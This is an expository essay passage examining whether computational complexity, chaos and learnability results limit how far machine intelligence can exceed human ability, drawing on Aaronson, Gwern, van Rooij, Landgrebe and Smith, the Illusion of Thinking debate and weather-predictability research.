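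Satisfiability programs can also handle very large problems. Gwern cites a planner by Jussi Rintanen that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into those variables and conditions.

These problems have a structure that programs can exploit. Aaronson says that practical cases often do, and that people usually abandon a line of thought long before it leads to a hopeless search. But he warns that people often run into the hard cases when they insist on the best possible answer. He also thinks that computers can almost certainly generate satisfiability problems at random so that nearly all of them are hard. A planner that solves a problem with 20 million variables may therefore fail on a much smaller one that has no useful structure.

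### Approximate answers

For most purposes, a nearly perfect answer is good enough. Gwern mentions a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, which would add at most 19 kilometres to a journey of 40,000 kilometres. Cook's group has since found a route through more than two million stars that is within about 0.0024 per cent of the shortest.

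AI itself depends on approximation. Gwern lists training neural networks as an intractable task, and finding the best possible connection strengths is intractable in general. Companies instead train every current language model by adjusting the strengths a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, and they stop when it works well enough.

Walsh accepts that AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, but argues that their quality is limited too. He expects that even a superhuman machine will be unable to find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems. Johan Håstad proved a similar limit for a version of the host's problem in which each condition concerns three different guests. Only one of the eight ways of inviting or leaving out those guests breaks the condition, so a host who tosses a coin for each guest will meet seven-eighths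 of the conditions on average. Håstad showed that, unless P equals NP, no quick algorithm can guarantee any fixed improvement on seven-eighths, even when some list would meet all the conditions.

That limit applies to guarantees that must hold in the worst case. For the travelling salesman problem on a general road network, an algorithm from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, and nobody has improved that guarantee by more than a minute fraction. In practice, programs find routes within a fraction of one per cent of the shortest.

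Results this good leave little room to improve on present software. A superintelligence could shorten the world tour by at most 0.0474 per cent. But Bostrom's definition compares machines with people, and a person working by hand could not plan a route through 1.9 million cities.

### Speed, resources and small advantages

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It leaves out constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth and still differ greatly in the size of problem they can solve. A person who checks one guest list a second needs 17 minutes to try every possible list drawn from 10 people. A computer that checks a billion lists a second can try every list drawn from 40 people in about the same time.

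Gwern adds that a machine can acquire more hardware. This doesn't help much where brute force is the only method, since a million times the hardware can handle only 20 more guests, but it helps a great deal where the computation required grows as n² or n³. Changing the problem is often easier. A robot that navigates a warehouse badly will do much better once its owners paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor.

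Gwern also disputes that small gains have small effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest was about 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94 per cent of the points against him. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small advantages matter most when agents compete or when gains build up over time, but a delivery company that shortened its routes by a further 0.05 per cent would hardly notice.

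Gwern's comparison with animals makes a similar point. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans still went to the Moon. Neuron counts are a crude measure, since elephants have three times as many as people, but the example shows that species can differ greatly in what they achieve despite diminishing returns. Finally, Gwern argues that AIs could transform society through numbers alone, because billions of copies of a human-level mind would matter even if none of them could solve a harder problem than a person can.

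### The same limit for people

If P and NP are different, the difference limits brains as well as computers. Aaronson calls it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" to think that this would stop computers from ever replacing human mathematicians. He sees no reason why a computer could not simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not a general method for NP problems.

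There is no sign that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If they could, they could also find the prime factors of enormous numbers, because a computer can turn factoring into a satisfiability problem. People are far worse at factoring than computers are.

A more promising reply for the sceptic is that people see patterns that programs miss. This would rescue the argument from complexity only if people could see a pattern that no efficient program could ever detect, and nobody has found one. The known examples defeat only some programs. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes without two sharing, but when programmers write this out as a satisfiability problem, many solvers try one arrangement after another without using the fact that there are more pigeons than holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the style of reasoning behind many such solvers needs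 exponentially many steps to settle problems of this type. Programs that can count settle them quickly.

### Does physics offer a way round?

Nature may allow more powerful machines than ordinary computers. Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, argued that soap films already solve an NP-complete problem. The problem is to connect a set of points by the shortest network of lines, which may meet at extra junctions. Dipping two glass plates with pins between them into soapy water produces a film that joins the pins, apparently at once.

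In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson used glass plates, copper rods and soapy water to test whether a soap film forms the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. He tried arrangements of three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more pegs it failed more often. The same arrangement could produce different networks on different attempts, and sometimes the film left out a peg. A film settles into a shape that no small change can shorten, even though a shorter one may exist, much as a rock can come to rest in a crevice halfway down a mountain.

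Quantum computers offer a limited advantage. Although describing the state of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, a measurement reveals only one of the 2ⁿ possible guest lists, so the computer must first make the right one likely to appear. In 1994 Charles Bennett and three colleagues showed that a quantum search through N possibilities needs about √N steps unless it exploits the structure of the problem. Lov Grover then found an algorithm that achieves this. For 100 guests, it reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵, which would take 13 days at a billion steps a second. For 200 guests, it needs about 10³⁰ steps, as many as an ordinary search needs for 100.

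Aaronson's survey also covers stranger proposals. In one, a person leaves a computer running, travels at almost the speed of light and returns when it has finished, but reaching that speed would take an enormous amount of energy. Another is to send information back in time, which would make NP-complete problems easy if it were possible. He suggests that physicists might eventually treat the hardness of these problems as a basic principle, like the rule that no signal travels faster than light. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) adopts a thesis of this kind, under which allowing a quick solution to such problems would count against a new physical theory.

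Aaronson offers a finite version of his claim in response to the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow without end and so has no bearing on a finite universe. He proposes that, given a list of who knows whom among 100 million people, no physical procedure can determine in general whether 10 million of them all know one another, even with a one-in-three chance of error and 10⁸⁰ seconds to work in. If he is right, this is a hard limit on any mind. Humans couldn't solve such a problem by hand either, so a machine subject to this limit could still be far above human level.

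### Chemistry

Chemistry seems to offer the sceptic better examples, because solving its hard problems has practical uses. Naam points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computation than it did in the 1950s, yet modelling chemicals is still difficult. Describing the exact quantum state of a group of electrons takes a number for every possible arrangement of the whole group. On a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two have a million combinations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations. Electrons are identical, so many of these numbers repeat, but at least 10⁵⁴ are different, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

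Naam's main example was protein folding, some forms of which are exponentially hard. AlphaFold, which doesn't simulate any electrons, now predicts the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them.

Fifteen years before DeepMind announced this result, Aaronson suggested why natural proteins might be manageable. A protein that folded unpredictably could harm the organism that relied on it, so evolution has probably favoured proteins that reach their proper shape without getting stuck. If engineers designed an artificial protein to represent a hard satisfiability problem, we would have no particular reason to expect it to fold quickly or reliably. Protein folding can therefore be intractable in general even though the cases biologists care about are tractable.

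Researchers have not found such shortcuts for other parts of chemistry. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines properties such as the colour of an LED. Physicists usually begin with density functional theory, which replaces the full quantum state with the density of electrons at each point in space. The simplest version treats the electrons as if they were spread evenly, and it often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, GW, accounts better for how electrons affect one another, but its computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for the simple method. The table assumes that the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons on a small supercomputer and that GW starts from the same time per step.

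| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, even a full version of GW was wrong by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

Calculations whose running time grows polynomially can therefore also be too slow, and the approximations that are fast enough may not be accurate enough. A more intelligent machine might find better ones, but a fast and accurate approximation may not exist for every property of every material. A neural network trained on approximate calculations gives results faster, but it tends to reproduce their errors. Quantum computers could help if engineers can build them large and reliable enough, because they can represent the state of many electrons directly.

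A superintelligence would often have to make a material and measure its properties, as chemists do today. This would slow it down, and it counts against stories in which a machine works out everything from the laws of physics. But it gives people no advantage over the machine, because they rely on the same approximations and need the same experiments.

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides a more direct test, because complexity theory applies to the search for proofs. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, so whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols is a question in NP, and the general version is NP-complete. In 1956, before anyone had defined NP, Gödel wrote to von Neumann that if there were a sufficiently quick procedure for finding whether such proofs exist, machines could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions.

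Machines might still replace mathematicians even if no such procedure exists, because mathematicians don't have one either. Aaronson explains that they use heuristics from evolution and from earlier mathematicians, and that they mostly ask questions that arise within a larger theory, which tend to be answerable. Fermat's Last Theorem looked like an isolated puzzle until mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves in the 1980s. They proved it about a decade later. Goldbach's conjecture still has few such connections, and nobody has proved it.

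AI has recently become much better at this kind of mathematics. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of research-level problems. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

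The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of Tier 4 problems were faulty and no system could get credit for them, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent in 2025.

Searching for proofs was as intractable in September 2026 as it had been fourteen months earlier, so intractability can't have kept the first score at 5 per cent. The later systems had more effective heuristics. FrontierMath does not show how far machines can surpass the best mathematicians, because its problems have known answers and a system can do no better than solve them all. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is stronger evidence on that point, because no person had found one.

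Aaronson expects that machines will have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, even after they overtake us. They may fail, as people have, to settle questions as isolated as Goldbach's conjecture seems to be.

### Codes that no mind can break

The hardest cases of a problem rarely arise in nature, but cryptographers look for them deliberately. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even with Grover's algorithm, a quantum computer would need about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to find the right one. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about 10 trillion years. Large quantum computers would break many of the ciphers that rely on factoring, using a fast method Peter Shor found in 1994, but cryptographers have already designed replacements.

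Nobody has proved that these ciphers are secure, and a mathematician much better than any human might find a weakness in one of them. The exception is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so even unlimited computation would not reveal which one the sender wrote.

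Someone who wants to read a secret message seldom has to break the cipher. According to Gwern, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency has planted bugs in computers on their way to customers, tapped fibre-optic cables, exploited faults in common software and used legal orders to obtain keys. An intelligent machine could look for similar ways around encryption.

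## Has it been proved that a human-level mind cannot be built?

Undecidable and intractable problems limit people as well as machines, so they are no reason to expect machines to stay at human level. But some researchers claim to have proved that nobody can build even a human-level mind, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they are right, we cannot reach superintelligence by the most familiar route, which is to build a machine that matches people first.

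### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most formal proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim that no feasible method of machine learning can find it. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless data about what people do and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

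Each example in Ingenia's data pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution D. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given length K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a new situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success is not negligible in the same sense.

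This is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, picking at random works 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100, the required margin over chance of 1/n² is 0.01 percentage points, so a program that picked a human-like behaviour 1.01 per cent of the time would meet the standard.

To prove that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of bit strings, each labelled yes or no, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

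1. Suppose that a fast method exists for Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, the method cannot have found one.
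5. The best program's score therefore reveals the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance. But that problem has no fast solution, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have none. So the fast method in step 1 cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly make the pieces and put them together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which they argue is impossible.

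### The assumption about the data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the weak point is step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, so a method could be good at learning human behaviour and still fail on them, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to learn from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. In that case, it shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

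One such pattern comes from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains patterns like this, and it has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy also applies the proof to photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally show that no program can learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A neural network did this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

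The 2012 network learned well partly because its design suited images. It looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Such built-in assumptions are called a learner's inductive bias. No one has proved that it is impossible to find a suitable inductive bias for human behaviour in general. Perhaps nobody ever will find one, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that someone will.

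Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy answers that the better data makes the task easier, but that requiring a method that works on any distribution may make it harder. He also notes that they emphasize the restriction that a computer must be able to sample the distribution efficiently. That restriction doesn't help, because a computer can easily produce examples from a hash function. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim of intractability in a 2026 article for psychologists. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* cites that article.

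The argument might be repaired by noting that people with pencil and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour might include unlearnable patterns. But the patterns become easier to learn if the data include the written working, and without it the task may become unreasonable. For example, neither a learning algorithm nor a person could predict the messages that someone encrypts with a secret one-time pad. Guerzhoy adds that most of the complicated algorithms people actually carry out probably exist as computer code, which a machine could learn from directly.

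Even a repaired proof would not rule out superintelligence, because Ingenia's problem measures how closely a program resembles people, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns how well it performs. A chess program could beat every grandmaster while playing very differently from them. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, not from human games.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced human minds, so if producing such minds is intractable, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He overlooks the possibility that the problem is intractable but a mind of human size was still within evolution's reach, since intractability describes only how quickly the required computation grows. Such a mind may then be within engineers' reach too, unless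 they would also need a planet and billions of years. That limit would be contingent, and the theorem does not establish how large it is.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different route in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

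1. AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough for this.
5. Nobody can therefore engineer intelligence that equals or exceeds ours.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They restate their case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), where it rests mainly on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

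Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player has about 50 pence after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about £13,000.

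Machine learning relies on future cases resembling those in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee good performance later. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can work well without one. Peters's gamble is also a poor example of something mathematics cannot describe, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, they need a reason beyond a lack of ergodicity to conclude that a human-level mind cannot be built.

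They also accept that the brain is a physical system and that it can respond well to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it.

The argument then depends on whether engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers aim only for the results. Human abilities also vary, so a machine only has to perform within the human range, without copying any particular brain. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level in turbulent air without predicting each gust, because it can measure the gust's effect and correct for it.

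Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers fall well short of this, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

He also finds a gap in the claim about mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems fit no known type of model, but an impossibility proof would have to cover unknown types too. A textbook on complex systems that they cite takes the opposite view and calls such systems algorithmic.

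In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They reply, correctly, that training may not find the right network, and that a mind in a changing world may not be a fixed function. The second is that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. They reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

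These replies count against copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they do not think the brain's workings would be uncomputable if we knew them, only that we cannot find them out in enough detail. That leaves open whether a machine could reach the same abilities in another way.

Landgrebe and Smith also doubt the evidence from AI test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models had also seen the solutions in training. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, compared with over 70 per cent on the older test, though the new problems were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests do not show that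 the ability is missing, and that models have kept improving on tests whose questions they cannot have seen.

Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with this, but they could reply that mathematics, unlike everyday life, has fixed rules. A better test of their view would be whether machines can do a job in changing conditions, such as running a business, for months without people correcting them.

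### What a transformer can work out in one go

Other theorems apply directly to language models. A transformer passes its text through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that, when a transformer has to answer immediately, nearly all known results limit it to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of components can solve.

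Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a series of swaps. To find the ball, you have to track the result of each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer immediately, it should fail when the list is long enough. Computer scientists believe this but have not proved it, because nobody has shown that such problems lie outside TC⁰.

The model can avoid the difficulty by writing down where the ball is after each swap, so that each new word has to account for only one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, studies how much such intermediate steps help. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on steps, a transformer can do anything a Turing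 machine can. In the proofs, the written text serves as the Turing machine's memory, and each step of the machine adds a few words.

The limit on a single pass can therefore be avoided, and today's reasoning models already avoid it this way. But the theorems show only that a transformer with suitable connection strengths exists, not that training will find it. Some problems also need a great many steps, and a real model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models, once stated precisely, depend on whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. The theorems do not settle this, because they concern only what a transformer could represent.

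### Tasks that need more computation than the model does

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims that language models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity or check whether such tasks have been done correctly. Suppose a task needs at least 10 trillion arithmetic operations, and a model does 200 billion for each word it writes. The model might guess or remember the answer, but it cannot work it out within a single word. Working it out would take at least 50 words, and probably far more, since much of the arithmetic goes into producing the words themselves.

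This limit applies to a model that works alone and has to keep its answer short, but an agent can usually run other programs. For example, multiplying two tables, each with 30,000 rows and 30,000 columns, takes 27 trillion multiply-and-add steps by the ordinary method. A model can write a program for this in a few lines, and a laptop can run it in minutes. The agent as a whole then does far more computation than the language model inside it.

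An agent can also use a proof assistant to check a proof, as the group that found the fifth Busy Beaver number did. The agent still has to write the right program and recognise when the output does not answer the question, and it may fail at either. But the amount of computation it can do per word does not prevent it from succeeding. People also use computers to multiply those tables, which they could not do in their heads.

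### The collapse on puzzles

Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment as evidence that reasoning models cannot handle new problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding a disk leaves the rules unchanged but roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

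The experiment compared models that reason at length with similar ones that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles and produced less text, while the reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones. Both kinds solved none of the large puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, they had reached that point by about ten disks, which take 1,023 moves.

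*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes much of this to the tests. Its human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the main objections for themselves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that failed them had made no mistake. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

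Another objection in the comment is that the models had to write out every move, which tests how much they can write as well as how they reason. With 15 disks, the full list has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, more than these models could write in one answer. This objection is weaker for ten disks, where the list would take only about 10,000 tokens.

Its third objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple method that works for any number of disks, so a long solution requires accuracy more than insight. As solutions get longer, even rare mistakes can look like a sudden collapse. The table shows how often a player would finish without a mistake if each move had the same chance of being right and nobody corrected errors.

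| Accuracy per move | 7 disks (127 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 15 disks (32,767 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99.9% | 88% | 36% | practically never |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 4% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 72% |

The ten-disk puzzle takes about a thousand moves, so a player who gets each move right 99 per cent of the time almost always fails, while one who is right 99.99 per cent of the time usually succeeds. A score of zero on large puzzles therefore does not show that a model has reached a fundamental limit. The model may only need to make fewer mistakes or catch the ones it makes. Engineers have many ways to achieve that, and a person attempting the puzzle from memory would need them too.

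Later in 2025, researchers at Cognizant tried one of these ways. They split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, gave each move to several small agents based on a language model, and had those agents vote on it. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The researchers had told the agents which strategy to follow, so the experiment tested reliability, not whether a model could discover the strategy.

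## How far can any mind predict and influence the world?

Chaos and missing data may limit what even a superintelligence could do. Nobody can measure the world perfectly, and small errors can grow until a forecast is useless. This makes planning in the real world harder than solving the Tower of Hanoi, where the player sees every disk and knows exactly what each move will do.

### How errors grow in a chaotic system

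A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but two almost identical starting states soon develop very differently. While the difference between them is small, it grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error in measuring the starting state, δ(t) is the error after a time t, and λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. At some size Δ, the error makes the forecast no better than the system's long-run average. The time this takes is the predictability horizon:

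T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within half a degree, errors double every three days, and a forecast that is off by 8 degrees is useless. The error reaches 8 degrees after four doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. With measurements ten times better, it lasts about 22 days, and with another tenfold improvement, about 32. Each tenfold improvement adds about ten days because an error takes about ten days to grow tenfold. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10³⁵ times better than the original.

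### Lorenz's fixed horizon

By this formula, good enough measurements could extend a forecast to any future time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a famous model of this kind in 1963. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), he went further and proposed that some fluids have a prediction horizon that no reduction in the starting error can extend.

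Errors in a weather forecast grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days, errors in the clouds within it double sooner, and errors in the eddies within the clouds sooner still. Small errors also spread to larger scales, so a forecast that started from a perfect map of the storm but left out the eddies would still go wrong.

Palmer (2024) gives a worked example in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each one as uniform. Suppose boxes 10 kilometres wide allow a good forecast for seven days. Halving their width removes some error, but the remaining errors are at smaller scales and grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, and so on. The last column shows what would happen if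 every halving added the same amount.

| Width of each box | Horizon in Palmer's example | Horizon with equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days | 7 days |
| 5 km | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 12.3 days | 14 days |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 17.5 days |
| Infinitely small | 14 days | No limit |

Lorenz's simplified model gave a prediction limit of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

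The real atmosphere may not have a fixed prediction horizon. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow imply one. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found evidence for the effect in weather models and past forecasts, but it was intermittent and applied only to disturbances too large for the fluid's own friction to smooth out. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, an actual butterfly could not cause a tornado because friction would damp out the flap of its wings.

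### A forecast for thirty days

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather on a past date and compared it with what had happened. They then worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods.

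For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error after ten days than the originals. In the worst case, the error fell by 77 per cent. The researchers also adjusted a set of 61 forecasts to fit up to 32 days of weather, and these stayed useful for 27.5 days. The changes were typically no larger than the usual errors in weather records, so the better starting states were consistent with the measurements.

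Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, while GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent.

Vonich and Hakim's next experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the result harder to interpret. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Changing about 90,000 numbers, equal to 0.25 per cent of the model's parameter count, again cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Using a separate correction for each day of the forecast reduced the error further, but was also more likely to fit accidents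 of the particular case. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer horizon.

GraphCast may also leave out the rapid growth of tiny errors, which is supposed to set the limit on prediction. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI weather models miss this growth because their training data omit small, fast movements of air. In the version of Pangu-Weather that advances in 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only two days. The models seem to learn the average effect of small air movements without the errors these movements bring.

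Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may have little effect on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere, which would explain how a model without those errors could follow the weather for a month. The question is still open, but either answer would limit a superintelligence fairly tightly. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, so a limit of two weeks to a month would let it forecast only one and a half to three times as far ahead.

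A superintelligence could still make good use of uncertain forecasts. Weather forecasters run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states to estimate how likely each outcome is. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine once the probability of a disaster passes a threshold, without waiting for it to happen.

### Pinball and the limits of foresight

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, used a simpler system, pinball, to argue that chaos limits intelligence. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of about 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's position a hundred times more precisely would make fewer than three more bounces predictable.

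Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with any amount of intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics prevents it from measuring the ball's position and motion with perfect precision, so it cannot know some things about the future. They question the common assumption that there is ample room to surpass humans in virtually all domains.

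AI Impacts distinguishes tasks by how much room they leave to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses leaves almost none and chess leaves a lot, while predicting a pinball's path over many bounces is too hard for any mind to do well. A sceptic would have to show that most important tasks are more like noughts and crosses or pinball than chess, and Heninger's calculation covers only pinball.

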